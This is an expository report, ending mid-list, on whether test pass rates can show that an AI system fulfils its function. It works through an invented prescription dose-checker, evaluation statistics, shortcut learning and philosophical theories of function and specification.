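# Whether statistical pass rates can establish that an AI system meets its specified function

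## The question and an example

To evaluate an AI system, people run it on a set of cases and count how many outputs are right. Developers use the percentage to decide whether to release a system, and hospitals, firms and regulators use it to decide whether to rely on one. People often draw the stronger conclusion that the system does what its makers designed it to do. Whether the percentage supports that conclusion is a question for statistics, software engineering and the philosophy of function.

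This report uses an invented example throughout. A hospital wants a system that reads each new prescription together with the patient's record. The system must flag every prescription whose daily dose exceeds the patient's limit, and no others. Before installing the system, the hospital tests it on 1,000 prescriptions, and it is right on 990.

Researchers are already testing AI on this kind of work. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compares large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind chatbots) with clinical pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions. In *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), Kousar, Han and colleagues asked eight LLMs 230 questions about over-the-counter paracetamol and ibuprofen. Their results will be useful alongside the invented ones.

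### The terms, on the example

A *trial* is one run of the system on one test case, scored as a pass or a failure. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in nearly the same way, and recommends several trials per case because a model's output can change from one run to the next. The hospital runs each prescription once, so it has 1,000 trials. The *pass rate* is the share of trials that pass, here 99%, and the *failure rate* is the share that fail, here 1%.

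The *scorer*, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which outputs pass. In the example, a pharmacist works out the right answer for each prescription and compares the system's output with it. When failures are this rare, the pharmacist's own mistakes matter, since ten wrong reference answers would equal the system's total number of failures. Kousar and colleagues had two people independently label all 230 of their questions using a shared guide, and the two agreed on 222. Some of those questions were deliberately vague, so the 3.5% disagreement rate does not carry over to the hospital, but a rate that high would obscure a failure rate of 1%.

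The pharmacist scores the system against a *specification*, a statement of what the system must do. If $D(x)$ is the daily dose in prescription $x$ and $L(x)$ is that patient's limit, the system must flag the prescription when $D(x) > L(x)$ and not flag it otherwise. Few AI tasks have a specification this exact. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) observes that for neural networks, the trained programs behind nearly all current AI, labelled examples are usually used in place of a specification.

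Even an exact rule involves choices that determine which answers count as correct. Kousar and colleagues show GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, approving 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. They count this as an error because their rules cap a single dose at 1,000 mg. The hospital's rule covers only the daily dose. If that limit were 4,000 mg, a checker that approved the same prescription would be marked correct.

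A *frequency claim* is about how often a system produces outputs of a given kind in stated conditions, such as "The system gives the right output on 99% of prescriptions like these". A *function claim* is about what a system is for, or what its makers designed it to do, such as "The system is designed to flag excessive doses". (Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing its function.) Everyday vocabulary does not separate the two. Evaluators commonly use "performance" for a pass rate. The EU's AI Act, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the performance of an AI system as its "ability … to achieve its intended purpose". A vendor who promises "99% performance" could be making either kind of claim.

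A single pass rate is also coarse as a claim about frequency, because it combines different kinds of error. If only ten of the hospital's 1,000 prescriptions had been excessive, a system that never flagged anything would have been right on 990. On Kousar and colleagues' questions, answering "no" every time would score 49.6%, the same as one of the eight models and higher than another. Two other models had similar scores, 53.0% and 54.3%, but the first approved 14.0% of the doses it should have refused and the second 48.2%. Even if the hospital's test set contained enough excessive doses to expose a system that never flags, a harder problem would remain.

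### Two systems with one score

Suppose two versions of the dose checker take the test, and each is right on 990 prescriptions.

System A works out the dose and compares it with the limit. Given "500 mg tablets, two tablets, four times a day", it calculates 4,000 mg a day and checks that against the patient's record. Its ten failures are misreadings, such as taking "every other day" to mean "every day".

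System B has learned which drug names usually go with excessive doses. It flags those names and ignores the amounts. This could work well if the hospital's ordering software fills in too high a default dose for a handful of drugs, and nearly all the excessive doses in the hospital's records came from those defaults. System B would then fail only when a doctor corrected the default or prescribed too much of some other drug.

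Each system is wrong on ten prescriptions and there are only two possible outputs, so A and B must agree on at least 980 of the 1,000. Nobody could tell from the score which one the hospital bought. Once someone repairs the ordering software, A works as before but B starts flagging correct prescriptions.

System B has real counterparts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink in the photograph was an excellent predictor of the right answer. The ink would not help in a clinic that wanted the network's opinion before a doctor had formed one.

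In their own experiments, they trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and patient records several times, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, which fixes a network's starting state. The networks did equally well on held-out data, meaning cases of the same kind as the training data but not used in training, yet they differed from one another on inputs designed to probe particular behaviours. The experiments are six years old and the networks were far smaller than today's LLMs, but the logic doesn't depend on size. If developers select only on the held-out score, their selection doesn't favour an A over a B that scores the same.

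Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future time and blue if first examined later. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that time. Reynolds argues that several descriptions of what a model is doing can likewise agree on every scored item and differ on the first unfamiliar one. More items drawn by the same rule may not help. Ten thousand more prescriptions from the same hospital, with the same faulty defaults, would leave A and B about as hard to tell apart as the first thousand did.

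### Why the question arises for trained systems

Had a programmer written the dose checker by hand, the core of it might look like this:

```
def flag(prescription, patient):
    daily_dose = prescription.amount * prescription.times_per_day
    return daily_dose > patient.limit
```

Anyone who knows the specification can check these lines against it. A reviewer who found `>=` in place of `>` would know, without running the program, that it wrongly flags every dose exactly at the limit. A test would reveal that mistake only if it included such a dose. A reviewer can also use the code to prove that the program is correct for every input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces such proofs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a small result about each instruction in a short program for computing factorials, then combined these results into a proof that the program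 always stops and gives the right answer.

A trained system has no such text to read. Its developers write code to train it, but *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the decision logic comes from the training data. The result is a very large table of numbers, in which no line corresponds to "compare the dose with the limit", even if the system makes that comparison. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a set of test problems for software-checking tools, describes developing such networks as a long process of trial and error that ends once predictive performance is satisfactory. A good score is therefore rather weak evidence about a finished network, because the developers stopped when they reached a similar kind of score.

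Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove that a deep neural network computes the right function, because nobody can mathematically define tasks like recognising cats or translating into Hindi. That reason doesn't apply to the dose checker, since the dose rule can be defined. But the hospital can't compare the dose rule with the rule the system actually follows, because it has no readable statement of the system's rule. Mathematical tools can prove some narrower properties of a network, for instance that small changes to an input don't change the output, but a network with that property could still be basing its answers on drug names.

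For tidy records, the hospital should probably use the three lines of code. But prescriptions also arrive as free text ("1–2 tabs every 4–6 h as needed, less if drowsy"), and the limit may depend on a kidney result somewhere in the notes. Turning this information into two numbers is the hard part of the job, and people use trained systems to do it.

### From 990 right answers to a claim about function

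In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a test score as a measurement that supports no interesting conclusion without further assumptions. They write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yield the inference $I$. They break long inferences into short steps and list the conditions for each, noting that one failed step can be enough to undermine the conclusion. The inference for the dose checker has five steps.

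1. *The scored outputs.* The test record shows 990 passes and 10 failures. This needs a scorer who applied the specification correctly. If the pharmacist used the wrong limits, the argument has failed before anyone generalises from it.

2. *The rate in the test.* That the system passed 99% of these 1,000 trials is arithmetic. That it would pass about 99% of further prescriptions drawn in the same way is an inference. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that evaluators who publish one figure often leave unclear which they mean. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for the inference: the test cases had no influence on the system, they are independent draws from one and the same source, and there are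 enough of them.

3. *The rate in use.* The hospital cares about next year's prescriptions, on all its wards. Small differences can matter here. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, and followed the original recipe as closely as they could, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, as Freiesleben and Zezulka report. The models did keep their ranking.

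4. *The way the successes come about.* The hospital has to find out whether it has System A, System B or something else. Support for this step has to come from evidence that would probably have looked different had the system been going by drug names, and the 990 passes are not evidence of that kind.

5. *The claim that the system meets its function.* This needs a decision about what the function is, and about how much failure is compatible with meeting it. The specification asks for every excessive dose, and the system has already been wrong ten times.

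Support for one step does not count as support for the next. Reynolds adds that even where every step has its own support, the chain can still fail at a join. He writes this as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

that is, good grounds for each of two inferences are not yet good grounds for running one after the other. His illustration comes from law. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the materials. Lawyers who review the drafts of a research tool catch 99% of its invented citations. Both findings may be true while a fifth of the finished memos are defective, because the tool leaves out a controlling case on one request in five and neither study looked for omissions. The hospital could make the same mistake by combining its 99% with a separate finding that pharmacists catch most of the errors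 that reach them. If those pharmacists review only flagged prescriptions, they never see an excessive dose that the system missed.

The five steps need not come in this order. The fourth step can support the third, because evidence that the system really computes the dose would be a reason to expect its pass rate to hold for drugs that were not in the test. The hospital could also install the system, have a pharmacist check a random sample of its decisions every month, and learn the pass rate in use directly. Reynolds calls this "replacement", meaning that local evidence takes the place of the projection from the test. Local evidence is often the better evidence about use, but System B would also do well on the monthly checks as long as the ordering software keeps its faulty defaults.

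## Deciding which claim is being made

The inference from 990 right answers ends in a claim about the dose checker's function, so the hospital needs to know exactly what that claim is. "The checker flags excessive doses" is too loose, because it could mean any of four things:

- *Function*: the checker is for flagging excessive doses.
- *Ability*: the checker is able to flag excessive doses.
- *Frequency*: the checker gives the right output on 99% of prescriptions in stated conditions.
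- *Working order*: the checker is working properly.

In an ordinary week all four claims may be true, and people use the same sentence to express any of them. When something breaks or someone finds a new use for a system, some of the claims can be false while others are still true.

| Case | Function | Ability | Frequency (99%) | Working order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose checker that has stopped flagging anything, on a ward where 1% of doses are excessive | true | false | true | false |
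| A program for summarising prescriptions, which a nurse finds can also pick out excessive doses, with 99% right | false | true | true | true |
| A sound dose checker, in a week when the network sends it the wrong patients' records | true | true | false | true |
| A dose checker that loses one record in ten through a memory fault | true | true | false | false |

The summariser is in working order as a summariser. The claims aren't completely independent, because nothing can work properly *as a dose checker* unless it is for checking doses. The table also has no row for a checker that is in working order but unable to do its job. Whether such a checker could exist depends on which theory of function is used.

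The hospital's test provides direct evidence about the frequency claim only. Its relevance to the other claims depends on what a function is, which philosophers have mostly debated using organs such as hearts and kidneys as examples.

### Theories of function

*Function and Probability* (Longy, 2006) traces the two main theories of function to a 1973 paper by Larry Wright and a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins. For Wright and his successors, a function is an effect of a thing that explains why the thing is there. Peacocks have big tails because big tails attract peahens, so attracting peahens is the tail's function. Philosophers call such theories *etiological*, meaning that they are based on causes. For Cummins, a function is a capacity that helps to explain what some larger system can do.

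Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, uses an assembly line as an illustration. The line can make a product because each worker or machine on it can do some simpler task, and that task is the worker's or machine's function on the line. In general, let $x$ be part of a system $s$, and let $A$ be an account of how $s$ manages to do something complicated, $\psi$. Then $x$ has the function of doing $\phi$, relative to $A$, when two conditions hold:

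1. $x$ can do $\phi$ in $s$;
2. $A$ gives a good explanation of how $s$ does $\psi$, and the explanation relies partly on $x$'s being able to do $\phi$.

For the dose checker, $s$ might be the hospital's whole process for giving medicines and $\psi$ the delivery of safe doses. A doctor prescribes, the checker flags excessive doses, a pharmacist reviews the flagged prescriptions and a nurse gives the drug. Flagging excessive doses is the checker's function in this process, provided that it can flag them. The checker that has stopped flagging anything therefore doesn't have this function, even if the contract specifies it.

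Cummins notes that people also use "function" to mean what a device's makers intend it to do. Someone might say a device's function is to prevent accidents, for example, even if it can't prevent any. He sets this usage aside because the things scientists most need to analyse, such as brains and organisms, have no designer to consult. He also thinks real and intended function may differ in some things that do have designers, and his examples in 1975 included "complex computers".

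Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Cummins's definition leaves out purpose. Under it, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, given their place in the water cycle, but clouds aren't for anything. A broken can opener is for opening cans even if it will never open one. Her alternative, first set out in a 1984 book, is the *proper function*, which an item can get in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did $F$, and exist because they did. Hearts get their function this way. Or it may be the product of something that has the function of bringing about $F$ and normally does so by producing such items. A can opener of an entirely new design gets its function the second way, from its inventor's intention. Producers sometimes work in bad conditions, so what they produce may be unable to do what it is for.

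Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a biological version, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Her fuller definition, quoted by Buller, refers to what earlier items of the same type contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. Neander thinks such a definition analyses a concept, whereas Millikan compares hers to "water is H₂O", a statement of what water is, whether or not people have that in mind, so conflicts with ordinary usage trouble her less. It follows, as Garson explains, that whether a trait *has* a function depends on its history, while whether it can *perform* that function depends on its present state.

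Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, holds that a part of an organism functions normally when it makes the contribution that is statistically typical of such parts. *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) develops a broadly similar account, in which an item's function is a typical way for items of its type to contribute to what a system containing them can do. If a view like Boorse's were right about AI systems, evaluators could establish normal function largely by counting.

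### Rare successes and frequent side effects

Counting successes can mislead in both directions about what something's function is. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is their function. Longy credits this example to Millikan, whose 1989 paper adds mating displays that usually fail to attract a mate. Longy also reports Neander's example that eyes would still have the function of letting people see if a pandemic blinded 75% of the population.

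Boorse could answer the sperm example by saying that a sperm typically contributes a small chance of fertilisation. The pandemic example is harder for him, because if three-quarters of people are blind, the typical eye contributes nothing to sight and blindness looks normal. A defender can measure the frequency over a longer period, so that the healthy centuries outweigh the bad years. But someone then has to choose the period. The obvious reason to choose one in which the pandemic counts for little is that eyes weren't working properly during it, and the frequency was supposed to establish what working properly is.

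An account of function can handle Neander's pandemic case without appealing to evolutionary history. According to *Rethinking Functions* (2024), people find out a trait's function by looking at well-functioning examples in appropriate conditions, which do not include pandemics. Lungs keep the function of oxygenating blood during a pneumonia epidemic because that is still how they would contribute to the organism's goals if they contributed at all. Neander's case therefore shows that a frequency needs some standard of appropriate conditions from outside the count, but it doesn't prove that function depends on history.

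Millikan argues that averages can't supply this standard. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's behaviour "under normal conditions" would be to explode. She looks instead to the conditions in which mice have lived and their behaviour has helped them survive. For the dose checker, the corresponding conditions are those its makers built it to work in. If the network sent it the wrong patients' records for most of the year, those conditions would be average on that ward but still wrong for judging the checker.

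An effect can also be frequent without being a function. A beating heart nearly always makes a sound, but making that sound is not its function. Selected-effects theories exclude the sound because it did not help our ancestors survive. Cummins has more trouble excluding it, because one can explain a mammal's "circulatory noise" by analysing it into the noises of its parts, including the heart. He replies that an analysis is worth having to the extent that the parts do simpler and different things from the whole and are arranged in a complicated way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises barely meets these criteria. He would reconsider if the heart's sound turned out to have some psychological role.

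System B, the version of the checker that goes by drug names, is regular in the way the heartbeat is, since it flags certain drugs almost every time they appear. An engineer who had only the output log might reasonably describe it as a detector for those drugs and would predict its behaviour rather well, but the hospital didn't buy a detector for those drugs.

There is also no frequency at which an effect becomes a purpose. Wright proposed in 1976 that an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because of that tendency. Millikan asks how strong the tendency has to be, and finds every answer arbitrary. Any pass rate chosen as the point at which a system acquires a purpose would be arbitrary too. A hospital may sensibly refuse to buy any checker that scores below 99%, but flagging excessive doses is as much the purpose of a checker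 that scores 98.9% as of one that meets the threshold.

Frequencies can still be evidence about function. Millikan thinks that nothing in the actual world has the intricate, well-adapted organisation of an eye without the kind of history that gives it a function. She compares such organisation to litmus paper turning red, which is a sign of acidity but isn't what acidity is. An archaeologist who finds that a strange bronze object predicts eclipses has learned something about what it was for. The hospital already knows what it wants the checker for, so if it learns anything from the 990 passes beyond the frequency itself, it learns about the checker's ability and working order.

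### A probability inside the function

When people learn a thing's function, they usually learn what to expect of it. Longy tries to account for this without denying that broken things have functions, and does so by putting a probability in the definition. An item of type $X$ has the function of doing $F$ if, as an $X$, it has some objective property $O$ that meets two conditions:

1. $O$ implies a probability $P$ of doing $F$ in circumstances $C$;
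2. the $X$s exist because of $O$.

The definition doesn't require $P$ to be high. $P$ varies by function, from tiny for sperm to close to 1 for hairdryers. Heart sounds fail the second condition, because the noise doesn't explain why hearts exist. The property $O$ also varies. For eyes, $O$ is roughly belonging to a species whose earlier members survived because their eyes could see. For the first hairdryers of a new design, $O$ is being built in a way that, by the laws of physics, gives them probability $P$ of blowing hot air. These hairdryers exist because the manufacturer knew this.

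Longy has to show that $P$ isn't just a measure of somebody's ignorance. She calls a probability *perspectival* if it depends on an arbitrary state of knowledge or a practical interest. For example, someone who knows what share of Parisian women between 35 and 45 are pregnant could use that figure as the probability that a particular 39-year-old Parisian woman is pregnant. The probability would change if they learned the figure for women between 38 and 40, and a scan would replace it with a yes or no. An *objective* probability doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. In a dice game, a die lands on four with probability 1/6 because human hands can't control the throw finely enough, however much physics the players know.

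She argues that factory defect rates can be objective too. A manufacturer decides what proportion of faulty hairdryers it can tolerate, say 0.5%, based on what its competitors achieve and what a fault would cost. Its engineers then choose how to stay under that figure. They could buy expensive parts, or buy cheap ones and install a device that removes 98% of the defective ones. If each bad part made one bad hairdryer, this device would let them buy parts of which 20% were defective. The proportion of good hairdryers then results from the process that made them all. The group "yellow hairdryers produced in Singapore in May 1999" has no such process behind it, so its defect rate would be perspectival.

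This probability is taken across items of one type, whereas an AI pass rate is usually taken across runs of one model. Suppose a factory tests 1,000 light bulbs and 990 light up. Nearly every bulb either works or doesn't, and 99% is the chance that a bulb from this factory works. The hospital's 99%, by contrast, is the share of prescriptions that a single model gets right.

A customer who exchanges a faulty bulb will very probably get one that works, but exchanging the prescription checker for another copy doesn't fix the problem. All copies have identical weights and, apart from variation between runs, fail on the same prescriptions, so if 50 hospitals install the checker, they all get a system that misreads "every other day".

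The checker's 99% also depends on both the model and the prescriptions. For a single prescription the figure is perspectival, since anyone who noticed "every other day" in the text would lower it. For the hospital's prescriptions as a whole it may well be objective, because the same doctors, patients and ordering software keep producing them (choosing which cases to count is a separate problem). This applies to System B as much as to System A, because B's success rate is an objective consequence of the ordering software's faulty defaults, which are a stable cause. A checker can therefore have an objective probability of being right even if it ignores the amounts.

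For a trained model, the closest equivalent of Longy's probability is a probability over training runs. The type is the training recipe, and the items are the models it produces. D'Amour and colleagues sampled such a population by retraining networks with only the random seed changed. Suppose the vendor did the same and produced 20 checkers, of which 12 worked out doses and 8 relied on drug names. The recipe's probability of producing a checker that works out doses would be around 60%, even if all 20 scored 99%. The hospital's 1,000 trials all test one model, so they sample only one item from that population.

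### When a failure is a malfunction

Whether the checker's ten wrong answers count as malfunctions depends on how reliable a working checker ought to be. Longy takes the idea of a *surefire* capacity, one that shows itself every time the circumstances are right, from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Solubility is an example, since a tablet that fails to dissolve in the specified conditions isn't soluble in the relevant sense. If flagging excessive doses were a surefire capacity, one missed overdose in suitable conditions would prove that the checker lacked it, however many other tests it passed.

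Most people apply a gentler standard to artefacts, on which an item malfunctions if it can't perform as well as normal items of its type. If normal items always succeed, one failure in suitable conditions proves malfunction. But if normal items sometimes fail, no finite number of failures proves it, because a normal item could fail that often by chance. Suppose a normal dose checker fails on 1% of prescriptions, with each failure independent of the others. In tests of 1,000 prescriptions, it would fail on 20 or more in about one test in 300, and on 30 or more in about one test in five million. More failures make malfunction more probable, and enough of them make it unreasonable to doubt, but they never make it certain.

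The standard also needs a normal item for comparison. A bulb manufacturer has thousands, but the hospital has only one model and would have to compare it with the vendor's results for the same version or with its earlier record on the ward. Such a comparison can expose a corrupted file or a broken data feed, but not a bad design, because every copy of a badly designed checker performs equally badly, so none falls short of the normal one. Millikan recalls Christopher Robin's train brake, a very good brake that "hasn't worked yet". On the comparative standard, a checker with a hopeless design could be in perfect working order, which would fill the gap in the table of cases. Cummins's definition leaves the gap empty, because a checker that can't flag excessive doses doesn't have that function.

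Whether the normal level is good enough depends on the users. Franssen argued in 2006 that calling a drill good means that a user who wants a particular result has a reason to use it, while calling it malfunctioning means that such a user has a reason not to. Franssen later explained that an artefact's qualities can give people these reasons because people use it to pursue their goals.

On this account, the same pass rate can support different verdicts. On a ward where a pharmacist reads every prescription, a 1% failure rate is only a weak reason to leave the checker switched off. If the pharmacist reads only what the checker flags, a missed overdose goes straight to the patient, and 1% may be a very good reason not to use it. It seems odd that a checker could start to malfunction because a pharmacist left. The comparative standard avoids that oddity, but it can't be used to judge whether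 a normal checker is any use. A hospital needs to make both judgements, and "it isn't working as well as this version should" and "we have reason not to use it" express them more clearly than "it's malfunctioning".

### What gives a trained model its function

The natural way to find out an ordinary tool's function is to ask what its makers designed it to do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) starts from this idea and adds that functions can change. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy. LLMs first learn to predict the next word, but developers then train them for other things, such as writing medical reports or answering questions to a user's satisfaction. The paper concludes that the initial objective doesn't settle what the finished system is.

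However, designers of trained systems leave most of the internal design to the training process, which suggests another source of function. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to score loan applicants. Nothing in its original structure had to do with credit. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to those of human assessors. With different data, the same starting program might have learned to work out people's political affiliation or favourite films.

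In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and they argue that a configuration of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the loss. They acknowledge one important difference, which is that mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière, who treat training as selection through learning. If this kind of selection gives an internal state the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation for another bridge is an error.

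It isn't obvious that training is selection in the required sense. Garson extends the selected-effects theory to learning, and to things such as neurons that outlast their rivals without reproducing. But he requires a population whose members last or multiply at different rates, to exclude cases such as hard rocks on a beach, which outlast soft ones although nobody thinks the purpose of their hardness is to resist erosion. Standard training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, and it is hard to say what its population would be. A developer who trains 20 models and keeps the best does have a population, but this selects only whole models, by their scores.

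Millikan's theory may apply to trained systems even if training is not a form of selection. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff argues against critics that Millikan's derived functions already cover traits that appear within an individual's lifetime. Training might pass on a function in much the same way. If people set it up to produce a dose checker, the resulting system's function would be to check doses.

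*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) goes further and treats every machine-learning system as layers of human intention. Someone has to choose the objective before any learning starts. In supervised learning, people label the examples and decide how to penalise errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fine-tune chatbots, the reward comes from people's judgements of the outputs. This is a good account of where objectives come from, but it doesn't show that an objective captures what the people who chose it wanted. The vendor wanted a checker that compares doses with limits. Training rewarded agreement with the labels on old prescriptions, and the faulty defaults let a model get nearly all of that reward by learning drug names.

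The labels can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* questions whether LLMs have the selection history needed to represent the world. It argues that before fine-tuning, their internal features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and annotations. If something similar holds for the dose checker, training on pharmacists' past decisions gave it the function of finding doses that those pharmacists *thought* excessive. Where they relied on an outdated limit, the checker would be performing that function when it repeated their mistake.

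So intention and training can disagree about System B's mistakes after the repair of the ordering software. If training fixes the function, B's detector for those names is doing exactly what it did when training strengthened it, and nothing inside B has malfunctioned. If the vendor's intention fixes the function, B is failing at its job. The appeal to training isn't even clear on its own terms. Before the repair, the names and the excessive doses nearly always came together, so a record of what earned the reward doesn't establish which of the two the detector was for. (Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about which rule a machine is following.)

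*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes to settle such disagreements by how people use the system. An AI system has the *deployment function* of doing $X$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $X$, whatever task they trained it on. The parts of a neural network are harder to account for, because nobody intended them to do anything in particular. Hurshman argued in 2024 that these parts have no functions derived from intentions, since engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about them. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted durable concrete, and the minerals have the function of forming plates because this contributes to what the Romans wanted. Similarly, a part of a network can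 have a function through its contribution to the job people give the whole system, and it malfunctions when it fails to make that contribution.

The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit the questions people ask. Researchers who study the inside of a network usually want to predict its failures and improve it at the tasks people now use it for, and so does the hospital. An objection comes from Longy, who rejects theories that let intention alone confer a function. If Boris installs a component in a machine, these theories imply that only his intention determines whether it is for cooling a liquid or for reflecting light. By the same reasoning, a hospital could give a weather model the function of checking doses just by deciding to use it for that.

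This may be a serious problem for a theory of what functions really are. It seems tolerable for judging an AI system against a specification, because a contract or written specification makes the intention public, and the weather model would promptly fail the test. The deployment function is then the better standard of success, since it is the only one of the two by which B's behaviour after the repair clearly counts as failure. Investigating what training rewarded is still useful for predicting where the failures will be.

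A system can also perform its function well without serving the purpose people have for it. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) distinguishes an artefact's *effect function* from its *purpose function*. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, while someone's purpose in using it may be to hang a painting. The paper warns about a system that classifies photographs of faces to detect criminals. It may sort the photographs as its labels require, but the purpose has no support in theories of crime, and the paper says that people should reject it. A higher pass rate against the same labels wouldn't provide that support.

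The pass rate may also describe only the current model, while the function belongs to the whole system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats a trained model as one part of an AI system, and describes designers updating the model so that the system keeps performing well. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital will still have a system for flagging excessive doses, but the 99% pass rate will have been measured on the old model.

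A claim about the dose checker's deployment function should also name the setting and the people whose purpose it states, because designers, deployers and users may want different things from a system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) draws on Carrara and Vermaas's account of artefacts, on which two artefacts designed to do the same thing can still count as different because they work in settings with different norms and expectations. The vendor may have designed the checker to give pharmacists a second opinion, while the hospital may use it to decide which prescriptions a pharmacist sees at all. Either way it is for flagging excessive doses, but if it misses an overdose in the hospital's use, no pharmacist will review the prescription.

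## Writing the specification so that a test can bear on it

"In this hospital, the checker is for deciding which prescriptions a pharmacist sees" is a reasonable statement of function, but no test result could contradict it because it doesn't specify which output is right for each prescription or how many wrong outputs the hospital will accept. The hospital needs a specification that includes both.

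### What a specification decides

When a program and a description of it disagree, one of them has to change. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) explains how to tell which one, using a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both). Someone who ordered the program treats the mathematical definition as a specification, so if the program returns 4 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, the program is wrong and needs fixing.

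Suppose someone finds the same program on a piece of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. For this person, the definition is a theory of the program. If the program returns 4, the guess was wrong, and the program doesn't need to change. The definition places the same condition on inputs and outputs in both cases, but it becomes a specification only when people treat it as the standard the program must meet.

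The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes an earlier version of the point from Turner's 2011 paper "Specification". A customer whose computer doesn't meet its specification expects a computer that does, not a revised specification. Likewise, the dose checker's ten failures give the hospital grounds for complaint, because it ordered a system that flags every excessive dose. An engineer trying to describe System A instead learns from the failures that it misreads "every other day" and adds this to the description.

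People can still revise a specification. The encyclopedia lists ordinary reasons for doing so, such as the client changing their mind, the system costing too much to build, or the definition contradicting itself. Turner adds that a specification often starts out as a theory of what the client wants. Developers interview people, get it wrong, and try again until everyone agrees. The theory has then "hardened into a rule", in Wittgenstein's phrase, and developers judge the system by it. The hospital's pharmacists might go through this process to decide whether the rule should cap single doses as well as daily ones, and it would be better to finish before the test.

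### Universal and statistical specifications

The hospital could write its dose rule in two forms. Let $R$ be the range of prescriptions that the checker has to handle, and let $F(x) = 1$ mean that the checker flags prescription $x$. A *universal specification* requires the right output for every input in the range:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } R:\quad F(x) = 1 \ \text{ exactly when } \ D(x) > L(x).$$

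A *statistical specification* requires the right output at or above a stated rate, for inputs drawn in a stated way:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[F(x) \text{ is right}\big] \geq 0.99.$$

Here $x \sim P$ means that $x$ is a prescription drawn by procedure $P$, for example at random from all the prescriptions that ward doctors enter next year. The dose rule still determines which outputs are right, and the statistical version relaxes only how often the checker has to follow it.

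One confirmed failure refutes the universal version of the specification. The hospital has ten confirmed failures, so the checker doesn't meet that version, and further testing can't change that. Failures need to be confirmed because the program may not be at fault. Turner points out that running a program also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. On the ward, an apparent failure might also come from a wrong patient record or a pharmacist's mistake in the reference answers.

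Passes can't prove the universal version unless the test covers the whole range. If the checker gave fixed answers and had to handle only one drug, in five tablet strengths and a few standard schedules, the hospital could test every combination. It can't do that with free text and thousands of drugs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point when he remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that tests can only refute claims about an AI system's behaviour, and that mathematical verification can't supply the missing proof as it can for traditional systems. This is right about most universal claims, but too strong for claims about a rate.

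Under the statistical version, a single failure does not refute the claim, and a large enough random sample can support it to a stated confidence. How strong the support is depends on how far the score exceeds the required rate. A score of 990 out of 1,000 is weak evidence that a checker is right at least 99% of the time, because a checker with a true rate of 98.9% would score at least 990 in nearly half of such tests. If the hospital had required 98%, the same score would be strong evidence, because a checker with a true rate of exactly 98% would score at least 990 in only about one test in 100.

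### The case for requiring a rate

Some programs give different outputs on different runs, so nobody can expect one particular result from each run, but people still have expectations about them. If an image classifier labelled most of a set of random pictures "golden baroque staircase", its users would think it was broken. Genco and Primiero (2023), in *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs*, propose replacing correctness with trustworthiness for such programs. They call a probabilistic process trustworthy if its output frequencies comply with a probability distribution that models its expected behaviour.

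They turn this into a check that a program can carry out:

1. Run the program $n$ times and collect the outputs.
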